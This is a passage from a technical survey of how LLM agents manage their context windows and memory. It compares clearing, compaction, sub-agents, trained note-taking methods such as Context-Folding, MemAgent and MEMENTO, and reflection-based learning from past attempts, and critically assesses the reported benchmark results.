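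Tool-result clearing is more selective. By default, Anthropic's version starts when the input reaches 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool results, and replaces older ones with short placeholders. The record of each call stays, so the model can still see that it opened a file and can reopen it if necessary. Developers can exempt particular tools and set a minimum amount to clear, which helps with the caching problem.

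Clearing works well when the lost results are easy to fetch again, as with He's review articles. It is riskier for a web page that may have changed or a test that took an hour to run. Clearing also leaves the agent's own commands and reasoning in place, and these can fill the window by themselves.

### Compaction

Compaction shortens everything in the context window, including the agent's reasoning and the user's messages. MemGPT used an early form of it. Anthropic's version starts at 150,000 tokens by default. OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction* describes letting the software decide when to compact, setting a token threshold, or forcing a summary at a chosen point, such as the end of a project phase. The last option is useful because a summary written halfway through a repair is more likely to omit something the agent is about to need.

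The summary loses the exact wording and order of events, along with any detail that seemed unimportant at the time. The agent may not notice the omission, since nothing in the summary marks it. The next compaction summarises the first summary, so details can disappear gradually. The agent can recover them only if they are also stored somewhere else, so OpenAI advises keeping cited facts in files. Developers can also specify what every summary must include. In OpenAI's example, an agent that reviews evidence for a compliance team has to preserve its open questions, cited facts and file locations.

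These instructions cover only the needs that a developer can predict, so some researchers train the model to write better summaries instead.

### Sub-agents and recursive language models

A sub-agent is a second run of a model with its own context window. The main agent starts it with a tool call, assigns it a task, and receives only a summary of the outcome. If a sub-agent opens 30 web pages to find one date, those pages never enter the main agent's window. Neither do its failed searches or its reasons for rejecting other dates, so the main agent has to repeat the work to recover them unless the harness saved the sub-agent's history.

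Xia and colleagues compared sub-agents with other remedies on three sets of search questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for two models:

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Compaction at a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Clearing all but the last three turns' tool results | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Clearing and compaction together | 62.9 | 60.2 |
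| Sub-agents | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Every method improved on the full history, but the agents also made more tool calls. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 averaged 21.7 with the full history and 57.4 with sub-agents, so part of the gain came from searching for longer instead of giving up. Sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5 and the worst of these four for GLM-4.7, perhaps because dividing a search into well-chosen subtasks is difficult.

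A recursive language model keeps the long input out of its context window. The harness stores the input in a programming environment, and the model receives only the question and a description of the data. The model writes code to search the data, print parts of it, or pass pieces to further model calls. With the eight review articles, the code could send each article to a separate call with the same questions and collect eight short answers. This method needs no token threshold, and the original input remains available throughout. The model can still miss something by searching for the wrong word or dividing a document in the wrong place. The cost depends on how many further calls the model makes.

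### Removing text that later work no longer needs

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, propose a more careful form of truncation called Context Window Lifecycle (CWL). The agent uses a tool to divide its work into episodes of exploration, such as reading files, and action, such as editing them. When it starts an action, it lists the explorations the action relies on. When it finishes an exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned.

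Once the input exceeds a budget (80,000 tokens in the main tests), a fixed program removes text without calling a model. It starts with the oldest finished action, because that action's edits are already in the files. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it. Within an exploration, it first removes reasoning, then long search results, then file contents and other small outputs, and finally everything else except the description. It checks the budget after each removal and never removes text from the user's messages.

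The agent can read a file again, but the reasoning it did at the time is gone. The method also depends on accurate labels. If the agent forgets to list an exploration, the program may remove it too soon. With smaller budgets, the agent had to explore the same code again more often. At about 50,000 tokens, it was as accurate as before, but this repetition made it take up to twice as long.

Semenov and Dorofeev tested CWL by having GPT-5.4 work through all 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session. Each run processed more than 80 million tokens and cost about $55. Over five runs, the agent solved 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when it started a fresh session for each task.

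This is good evidence that a long session need not harm later work. It is much weaker evidence that CWL keeps the right information, because no task depended on earlier ones, and fresh sessions with no history did equally well.

A small case study compared CWL with compaction on related tasks in three software projects. CWL cost 23% less. In the Linux kernel project, the agent with CWL could reuse details of its earlier code, while the agent with compaction had to look them up again. Both agents finished the first three tasks but struggled with the fourth, where the agent with CWL got stuck in a loop until a person intervened. Each method was run only once per project, so the difference could be due to chance.

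The explanation for CWL's savings is also doubtful. Semenov and Dorofeev report costs 20% to 70% lower than in sessions with no cap, and they attribute the savings to a stable input that produces cache hits. But they acknowledge that removing text near the start of the input breaks the cache for everything after it. The simpler explanation for the savings is that shorter inputs cost less.

### Folding that the agent can undo

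Su and colleagues measured these tradeoffs by running six strategies on the same 50 coding tasks with a budget of 16,000 tokens. One strategy kept the full history and another used compaction. The other four changed only tool results, by shortening old ones, replacing them with placeholders, removing lines that seemed irrelevant, or moving them to a separate store.

Only compaction reliably stayed within the budget. The other five strategies exceeded it in 38% to 86% of cases. Compaction needed a median of four summaries per task, each taking about 38 seconds. Placeholders required no extra model call, but the harness kept editing old text as more results aged, which reduced caching. On one run, only 23% of the input came from the cache, compared with 84% for the full history. The lost caching accounted for 31% of the placeholder strategy's total cost.

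Four of the strategies also permanently lost between 17% and 48% of all tool output, while the separate store lost none. The losses were this high even though the researchers counted a result as recoverable if the agent could reread the same unchanged file.

Su and colleagues designed ReFold to avoid these problems. It keeps the complete history outside the model's input and shortens only the copy that the model receives, in two ways:

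- **Deduplication** replaces repeated text with a pointer to its first appearance. If an agent reads the same file twice, the second copy becomes one line.
- **Folding** replaces a finished step with a short note. With each response, the model describes its current step in one line and lists any recent steps whose output it no longer needs.

ReFold rewrites old text only once every three steps, so most calls can still use the cache. The latest three to five steps always stay in full. If the agent needs something that ReFold removed, it issues a "restore" command with the step's number. The harness then adds the original text to the end of the input, which leaves the cached part unchanged.

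In tests with two Qwen models on five sets of 50 tasks, ReFold used 18% to 60% fewer tokens than the full history, and the estimated cost fell by 2% to 45%. The number of tasks solved in each set ranged from one fewer to three more. On a crowded server with 48 sessions running at once, however, the number of solved tasks rose from 7 to 32, probably because smaller inputs left more memory free and more tasks finished in time.

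The value of the restore command is less certain. The model has to detect that it needs the missing text, although the notes provide a clue. Losing text permanently also seems to have done little harm on these tasks. With compaction alone, the model solved 37 or 38 of the 50 tasks at every budget from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, compared with 38 with the full history. Restoring text would probably matter more in longer projects, where an early detail can become important much later.

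### When the agent ignores a fact in its window

An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its window. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral state decay". In one of their examples, a simulated airline customer claimed to have Gold status. A lookup showed that he was a regular member, but the agent still gave him compensation based on his claim. In other cases, agents broke requirements they had identified earlier or retried commands that had already failed. The researchers do not measure how often this happens.

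They address this with a second model, the memory agent, which runs after every step of the main agent. It reads the last eight messages and updates a set of notes on progress, known facts, and what the main agent has tried. It then either writes a short reminder for the main agent's next call or adds nothing. In the airline case, it reminded the main agent to rely on the verified record.

The researchers tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

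| Benchmark | Main agent | Solved without reminders | Solved with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The largest gains came when a stronger model advised a weaker one, so some of the improvement may reflect better advice. When Opus 4.6 advised another copy of itself, the gain on Terminal-Bench was only two of the 85 tasks.

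A further experiment on τ²-Bench makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the memory agent's notes or to its option of staying silent. Sonnet 4.5 solved 153 of the 278 tasks alone and 170 with the full system. It solved 171 when the memory agent had to give a reminder at every step, 169 when the agent kept no notes, and 169 when Mem0's ordinary search replaced the agent. The full system comes first on the average that Wu and colleagues emphasise, which weights the three businesses equally, but it leads constant reminders by only 0.8 points.

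The clearest difference was between selecting information and showing all of it. The main agent solved only 163 tasks when it received the complete notes at every step. The quality of the memory agent also matters. On a separate set of command-line tasks, the main agent did slightly worse with an untrained 27-billion-parameter model as its memory agent than with no reminders.

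## Can a model be trained to decide what to keep?

Developers can train a model to decide what to keep, although much of the improvement they measure comes from the model getting better at the task itself. The methods in the previous section relied on fixed rules or on an untrained model's judgement, which can be poor. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a note-taking tool for answering questions about long books. Its instructions described the tool, and only saved notes would survive when the harness cleared the context window, but GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on 337 test questions.

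### Why memory decisions are hard to train

Models are usually taught a skill by training on correct examples, but it is hard to say what a correct note contains. If an agent deletes an error message at step 10, the deletion may do no harm until step 60, when the agent needs the message. Changing a note also changes every later input, so the agent may search for different things and get different results. A recording of one run therefore can't show how the task would have gone with a better note.

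Rewriting the context also complicates the training calculation. An ordinary agent run is one growing text, which the training program can process in a single pass. If the agent replaces its history with notes twice, the run becomes three texts, linked only by the notes. The program has to compute the probability of each action from the text the model had at the time. Using the full transcript would train the model to rely on information it had already deleted.

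*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) solves this problem by storing each context as a separate training sequence. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) instead joins the contexts into one sequence and applies a mask that hides deleted text from every later token.

### How a final result trains an early note

Reinforcement learning does not require examples of good notes. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the results, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

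Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's advantage. Suppose an agent has to find out when the architect of a town's library died. It searches once, writes a note, clears its window and continues from the note. It makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Note after the first search | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
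|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The architect's name | Correct year | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | The library's opening date | Wrong year | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | The architect's name | Misreads the year | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | The library's address | Gives up | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first attempt's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. The training program copies this number to every token that the model generated in that attempt, but not to text from search engines and other tools. It does this in both contexts, so the note receives credit for an answer that came after the window was cleared. *MemSearcher* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-context GRPO.

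This way of assigning credit is crude. Attempt 3 contained the same useful note as attempt 1, but training on attempt 3 makes that note less likely because of a later mistake. The method therefore depends on averaging over many attempts. In this group, the note with the architect's name has an average advantage of +0.58, and the other two notes each have −0.58.

To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far one round can move the model. For each token, it maximises

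min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A)

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Sun and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. If a token in attempt 1 had a probability of 10%, the model gains nothing from raising it above 12.8% in that round.

GRPO can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. GRPO also cannot reinforce note-writing in a model that never writes notes, so some developers first train the model on examples of it.

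### Context-Folding

In Context-Folding, the agent does token-heavy work in a temporary branch and keeps only the result. This differs from folding in ReFold, which shortens steps after they have happened. The agent has two special tools:

- **branch** takes a short description of a subtask and detailed instructions for it. The agent then works on the subtask in a separate context that begins with a copy of the main thread.
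- **return** takes a message about the outcome. The harness removes everything the agent did in the branch, adds the message to the main thread and continues from there.

For example, an agent fixing a bug could open a branch to find the faulty function, read 30 files there, and return with one file name and line number. The text before the branch stays in the cache. A branch resembles a sub-agent, but it starts with the main thread's history. The agent cannot open one branch inside another.

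Sun and colleagues found that a reward for the final answer alone did not teach the model to use these tools well. It did too much work in the main thread, and it often continued with the next subtask instead of returning. Their method, FoldGRPO, therefore adds a penalty Q to the reward of particular tokens:

- **Overfull main thread:** Q = −1 for the main thread's tokens once it exceeds half the context limit, except in turns that open a branch.
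- **Straying from the subtask:** Q = −0.2 for all tokens in a branch if another model, GPT-5-nano, judges that the agent did work outside its instructions.
- **Failed tool call:** Q = −1 for the tokens in that turn.

The advantage of a token becomes (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R). In the library example, the advantage of tokens in an overfull main thread of the successful attempt would fall from +1.73 to −0.58, the same as in a failed attempt. For tokens in a branch that strayed, it would fall only to +1.27. The penalties change nothing in a failed attempt, because the reward is already zero and the formula clips negative values to zero. FoldGRPO thus mainly teaches the model to avoid overfull main threads and straying branches in attempts that succeed. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, a later version of the paper, calls the method FoldPO.

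Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, and tested it on 150 search questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents that used summaries or folding had a window of about 32,000 tokens, which they could fill up to ten times. The full-history agents below had a window of about 327,000 tokens.

| Method | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
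|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | None | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Full history | GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | None | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| Summaries | GRPO | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding | None | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding | GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding | FoldGRPO | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The comparison with the trained full-history agent is more important than the comparison with summaries, which the abstract emphasises. Folding beat the full-history agent by 8 points (12 questions) on the search test and by 0.6 points (3 problems) on the software test. Matching the full history with a tenth of the window is still useful. The folding agent also made almost twice as many tool calls as the full-history agent on both tests, so some of its lead may come from working longer.

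Ordinary GRPO raised the folding agent's search score by 14.7 points but made its context management worse. The main thread grew from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300, and the share of runs that finished within the limit fell from 81% to 74%. Most of the improvement on these questions must therefore have come from better searching. FoldGRPO shortened the main thread to 7,800 tokens, raised the share of finished runs to 94% and added another 5.3 points. The paper's text gives this last gain as 7.7 points, which does not match its table. With only 150 questions, a difference of 5 points could be due to chance.

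The wording of the instructions mattered more than training. Before any training, the agent answered 47.8% of the search questions with Sun and colleagues' instructions and about 8% with the benchmark's default instructions.

### Overwriting a fixed-size memory

In another group of designs, the model keeps a small block of text that it rewrites at every step. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to long documents. The model receives the question, its current memory of up to 1,024 tokens and the next 5,000 tokens of the document. It writes a new memory that replaces the old one, and the harness then loads the next part. After the last part, the model answers from the question and the memory alone. The window never needs to exceed about 8,000 tokens, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the document's length.

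MEM1 and MemSearcher apply the same idea to agents that search. In MEM1, each new memory also contains the model's reasoning about what to do next, so remembering and planning are one step. MemSearcher separates them, with the model reasoning and searching first and then updating its memory with what it found. Both systems limit length without directly rewarding the model for being brief. MEM1 automatically deletes the older text, and MemSearcher sets a maximum length for the memory.

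When a model overwrites its memory, a fact lasts only if every rewrite copies it. A document of 3.5 million tokens requires 700 rewrites. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of keeping a fact, a fact from the first part would have only a 50% chance of reaching the end. The trained 7-billion-parameter version of MemAgent did much better than this would suggest, answering 81.3% of questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 71.9% at 3.5 million. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size without this training, had the full text in its context window. Its accuracy fell from 52.3% at 7,000 tokens to 1.6% at 896,000.

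The slow decline with length is good evidence that the model learned to keep what it needed. However, MemAgent was already 29 points ahead at 7,000 tokens, where the document had only two parts and the untrained model could easily hold all of it. Most of that lead probably reflects practice on the task, since Yu and colleagues generated the test questions the same way as some of the training questions. The task also suits a small memory, because the model is given the question at the start and nearly all of the document is irrelevant. On shorter documents with more relevant information, the 7-billion-parameter MemAgent averaged 48.2%, compared with 34.7% for the untrained model.

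The best memory size depends on the questions. Yuan and colleagues found that 256 tokens were enough for Bamboogle, a set of fairly simple questions, but accuracy on the harder Musique set kept rising up to 1,024 tokens.

### Choosing operations on a store

Memory-R1 and Mem-alpha, two designs from 2025, train a model to maintain a store of separate entries. In Memory-R1, the model chooses among Mem0's four operations: add, update, delete or do nothing. Mem-alpha gives the model tools for editing a store with separate sections for core facts, events and general knowledge. In both, the reward depends on whether an agent can later answer questions from the store.

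A store avoids the copying problem because an entry stays the same until the model changes it. But it also makes training noisier, because a failed search can make a good decision to save something look like a bad one.

The training questions also determine what the model learns to keep. Suppose Ana moves from Porto to Leeds and the model deletes "Ana lives in Porto". The deletion lowers the model's reward only if some training questions are about where she used to live. This is less of a problem for an overwritten memory when the model is given the question in advance, as in MemAgent. A personal assistant does not get its user's future questions in advance, so its developers have to guess which questions to train on.

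### Compacting before the window is full

*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent to compact its context whenever it finished a stage of its work, such as locating the cause of a bug, instead of waiting for a token threshold. Before training, the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely compacted early even when its instructions explained how.

To produce training examples, GPT-5.5-Codex reviewed the model's work on coding tasks, checking when the model compacted its context, what its summary contained and what it did next. The reviewer replaced poor choices with better ones before the harness carried them out, so the rest of each run followed from the corrected version. After training on 1,052 of these runs, the model was trained further with GRPO, where the only reward was for passing the task's software tests.

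| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Corrected examples | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| Corrected examples, then GRPO | 39.6% | 24.5% |

All three agents had a window of 256,000 tokens, and none filled it. The final agent compacted on 58.5% of the SWE-bench tasks. Its summaries were also more complete than those of the agent trained only on examples. A keyword search found that 2.2% of them lacked a concrete next step, compared with 8.2% for the other agent. But a complete summary can still be useless. In one run before GRPO, the summary recorded an unresolved syntax error and then proposed finishing, and the program failed with a syntax error.

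To measure the value of compaction, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran the final model again but ignored its requests to compact. It solved 19.9 percentage points fewer tasks with a budget of $0.10 per task, but only 1.9 points fewer with $4.00. Compaction therefore saves a lot of money, but most of the 9.2-point gain over the untrained model seems to come from better coding. Even the 1.9 points may overstate the benefit of compaction, because the model had learned to work with short histories and was less used to long ones. The experiments did not include a second agent trained by the same method with its full history, which would have shown how much compaction contributes.

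### How much of the gain is memory?

MEMENTO gives the clearest breakdown. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens, with at most 20,000 tokens in the window. The agent searches the book and can save notes at any time. They asked a larger model, GLM-5.3, to insert notes into recordings of its own successful runs, and trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 of these before using GRPO. The reward was

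R = λ₁F + F(Y + λ₂M + λ₃[1 − (Y − p)²])

F is 1 if the answer is in the right format, Y is 1 if it is correct, and M is 1 if the notes meet simple rules about their number, timing and variety. The last term rewards the agent for stating a confidence p close to Y. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.19 on this term, while a right one scores 0.99. The λ values set the weight of each term.

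They then tested each stage of training with three harnesses. The first stops at the end of one context window. The second uses what MEMENTO calls context folding, which has no branches. It replaces older history with the saved notes and keeps everything after the latest note in full. The third adds backtracking, so the agent returns to an earlier note and tries again if its confidence is low.

| Training | One window | With folding | With folding and backtracking |
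|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.6% | 36.9% |
| Examples | 34.4% | 46.6% | 59.1% |
| Examples, then GRPO | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

Training raised accuracy by 29 points even when the agent had only one window and could not continue from its notes. Folding added 8.3 points to the fully trained agent. Backtracking added about 1 point, although it used 43% of the agent's tokens. Better searching and answering so contributed much more than memory. But the benefit of folding depended partly on training, since folding added only 3 points to the untrained model, which rarely recorded anything useful.

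The exact form of folding mattered little. In a separate test, keeping the recent history gave 66.27% accuracy, and starting a new window with only the notes gave 65.36%. The difference could be due to chance, though folding also used about 5% fewer tokens.

The model needed the training examples to learn to take notes. When Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used GRPO without them, the model almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps. Its early notes were poor, so continuing from them rarely led to a correct answer, and it learned to avoid running out of space instead. This agent reached 57.5% with folding, compared with 66.3% for a similar agent that started from examples.

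### Other tasks, longer inputs and larger models

The trained skills carry over to similar tasks. MemSearcher was trained on two sets of questions and beat most rival agents on five others, but all seven consist of short factual questions that it answered from Wikipedia. MEMENTO was not trained on NovelQA, a set of questions about books, but accuracy there rose from 39.8% to 64.9%. There is much less evidence that the skills carry over to different kinds of work. MemAgent scored 0.1 to 2.8 points higher than untrained models of the same size on summarising reports and meetings, measured by overlap with reference summaries. Zhou and colleagues trained separate versions of MEM1 for answering questions and for shopping online. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether MEMENTO's note-taking helps with web research or software.

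Transfer to longer tasks looks better. Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1 on two questions at a time and tested it on up to 16, where it scored 3.5 times as high as an untrained model twice its size. The Context-Folding agent had at most ten branches per task in training, but opened an average of 32.6 when given 50 questions at once. Both tests are easier than their length suggests because the questions are independent, so the agent can discard everything but the answer after finishing each one. A software project is harder because a decision in the first hour may constrain the work in the tenth.

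The benefit also holds across small models of different sizes. MemSearcher's lead over the best rival agent was 3.3 points with 3 billion parameters, 5.3 with 7 billion and 3.4 with 14 billion, though different research groups trained the rivals. These experiments provide little evidence about the much larger models in commercial agents, because the largest model trained in any of them had 36 billion parameters.

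GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, scored 69.3% in MEMENTO's harness without special training, slightly above MEMENTO's 67.8%. It did so even though it almost never took notes that met the rules. With the whole book in its window, it scored 74.3%. For a model of this size, the case for trained memory may depend more on cost than on accuracy, since running the full test cost $1,270 with whole books and $48 with MEMENTO. GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% in the same harness, but this is little evidence about memory because only 21.4% of its runs ended with an answer in the required format.

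A trained policy is also tied to the model it was trained on. Semenov and Dorofeev, whose own method, CWL, needs no training, raise this objection to Context-Folding. GRPO training for MEMENTO took about 1,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $8,000 at the rental price that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues use. This is affordable for a model with 8 billion parameters, but a developer would have to pay again for each new model, and probably after any major change to the harness.

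## How does an agent turn past attempts into reusable knowledge?

An agent turns past attempts into reusable knowledge by reading its own logs, writing down what would have helped, checking this against what happened, and storing the result where a later run will find it. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's integration tests, and 40 of them fail with "connection refused". The agent spends an hour editing code before it discovers that the database is not running. The session log has thousands of lines, but the useful part is one rule: "Start the database before running the integration tests. If they fail with 'connection refused', check the database before changing any code."

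An agent could also keep only the log and search it later. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports no benefit on software tasks from letting agents search their past sessions, provided they had other sources of context. The report is informal, but theahura's company had built a product around such searches, so the finding goes against the author's commercial interest. One likely reason for the result is that the finished code already contains most of what the sessions established. The log also records failed attempts, which the code leaves out, but it doesn't label them as failures, so a search for "integration tests" may return an hour of pointless edits.

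### Ranking memories and drawing conclusions from them

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to get more out of a log than a search can. Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. Every character had a memory stream, a dated list of short sentences about what it had seen, done and heard. Before a character acted, the program scored its memories:

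score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new, with brushing one's teeth near 1 and a break-up near 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current query. The program rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them.

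This score can fix the problem that plain vector search had with the query "Where does Ana live?", which matched the outdated sentence about Porto best. With invented hours and importance ratings, the ranking changes:

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency, rescaled | Importance, rescaled | Relevance, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana has moved to Leeds" | 24 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 6 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 2.48 |
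| "Ana lives in Porto" | 400 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.75 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 1.75 |
| "The car needs new tyres" | 2 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.33 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

However, recency depends on when the program last retrieved a memory, not on when the memory was formed. If the program retrieved the Porto sentence an hour ago for some other reason, that sentence now has the highest recency of the three. Its score rises to 2.75, and the score for Leeds falls to 1.60. Retrieving an outdated memory once therefore makes the program more likely to retrieve it again.

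Ranking can only return old observations, so Park and colleagues added a step called reflection to produce new conclusions. It ran whenever the importance ratings of a character's recent memories added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The model received the 100 latest memories and proposed three general questions that those memories could answer. The program retrieved memories for each question, and the model wrote five insights, citing the memories that supported each one. For example, it could conclude from several records of a character reading and taking notes that he was dedicated to his research. The program added these insights to the memory stream, so later reflections could build on them.

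The citations make it possible to check an insight, but the program did not check any. Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers for believability, not accuracy. The full system ranked above a version without reflection, but a believable character can still be wrong about its neighbours.

### Learning from failure in words

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) applied reflection to tasks that an agent can fail. In their system, *Reflexion*, an evaluator scores each attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the harness includes it in the input for the next attempt at the same task. In a text game about household chores, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp and ran out of moves. It wrote that it should have found the lamp first. It also recorded which desk the lamp was on and planned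 to start there on the next attempt.

With up to 12 attempts at each task, the agent solved 130 of the 134 chores, more than an agent that retried without reflections. But the method depends on an accurate evaluator. On programming problems, the model wrote its own tests to check its programs. Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. The model's tests for MBPP passed wrong programs 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for HumanEval, so the agent often stopped with an incorrect answer.

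The reflections were also of little use in other tasks, because a note about the lamp on a desk in one house does not help in another. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticizes Reflexion and similar methods for building a context for a single interaction and so not accumulating knowledge over time.

### Saving working code

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored what it learned as programs. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The model chose a goal, such as making an iron pickaxe, and wrote a short JavaScript program to achieve it. The harness ran the program in the game and returned any errors, and the model revised the code over a few rounds. A second call to GPT-4 then checked the character's inventory and surroundings to judge whether it had reached the goal. Voyager saved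 only the programs that passed this check in its skill library.

The library stored each program under a vector of its description. For a new goal, the harness retrieved the five most similar programs, which the model could call from its new code. A program for making an iron pickaxe could use an earlier one for mining iron, so the model did not have to solve that part again. In a new world, Voyager achieved unfamiliar goals in fewer rounds with its old library than without it.

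Without the check, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of items. Unlike written advice, code can be run again to see whether it still works. The coding agent could save the first half of its database rule as a script that starts the database and then runs the tests, but a script can't express the second half, which is about how to interpret an error message.

### Lessons for other tasks

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores written lessons meant to apply to new tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer. It then extracts up to three lessons, from failures as well as successes. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The model is instructed to leave out the names of particular websites and the wording of particular requests, because these would tie the lesson to one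 case.

In one example, a user asked when she had made her first purchase from an online shop. The agent without memory looked at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. The agent with ReasoningBank had a lesson from an earlier task, which was to go through the whole order history, and it found the right date.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. The value of learning from failures is less certain. On the 187 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 49.7% of the time with lessons from all attempts and 46.5% with lessons from successes only, a difference of six tasks. Its success rate on these tasks fell to 44.4% when it retrieved lessons from four past tasks instead of one.

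ReasoningBank appends new lessons to the old ones. Over time, such a store accumulates duplicates and mistakes, so a person or a program has to edit it.

### Editing notes without rewriting them

When a model tidies its notes by rewriting the whole text, it can lose useful information. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that rewrites all its notes after each task, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without notes.

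Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. They report only one incident, from a rival system, and do not say how often such collapses happen. But the cause is general. As in MemAgent, each rewrite has to copy whatever should last, so a single poor summary can delete 60 tasks' worth of work.

The ACE method divides the work of learning from past attempts among three roles. The Generator attempts the task and marks which notes were helpful or misleading. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons, over several rounds if necessary. The Curator turns these lessons into a few short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the collection, so the model never has to reproduce old notes.

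Each entry has an identification number, a short piece of advice and two counters, "helpful" and "harmful". The database rule could be entry 14, with a helpful count of 3 and a harmful count of 0. If a later run finds that the same error also occurs when a password has expired, the Curator can add an entry about passwords without changing entry 14. If entry 14 starts to mislead the agent, its harmful count goes up. The program also removes duplicates by comparing the entries' vectors. This carries some risk, because two entries can have similar wording but give different advice, as the sentences about Porto and Leeds did.

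DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles in the main experiments, so the improvement in AppWorld scores did not come from a stronger model's advice. But like Reflexion, ACE needs reliable feedback. On AppWorld, the agent can usually tell whether its code ran. When the task was labelling figures in financial reports, updating the notes during the test without the correct answers made the agent less accurate than having no notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the notes in such cases.

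They also argue that notes should be long and detailed. Methods that aim for brevity tend to produce advice such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which a model hardly needs. But they accept that some tasks require only one reusable rule.

### Reviewing notes between sessions

Reflexion and ACE update notes as soon as a task ends. Consolidation happens later, between sessions, when an agent can compare records from many tasks. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming", in which the model rereads and edits files but its weights do not change. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* describes it as a feature of Anthropic's service for running agents. Developers decide how often it runs and whether to approve its changes before they take effect.

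Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which came out on 6 November, explains the idea and reports several experiments, all of them Anthropic's own tests of its own models. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for programmers, lists the four layers into which Anthropic divides memory:

| Layer | What it contains | How a later session uses it |
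|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The original record of requests, actions and observations | The agent searches or rereads it to find out what happened |
| Memory notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent chose to save | The agent opens the relevant files |
| Representations | Organised knowledge, such as a wiki with a page for each topic | The agent follows links between pages |
| Injected context | A short text with the most important information | The harness includes it at the start of every session |

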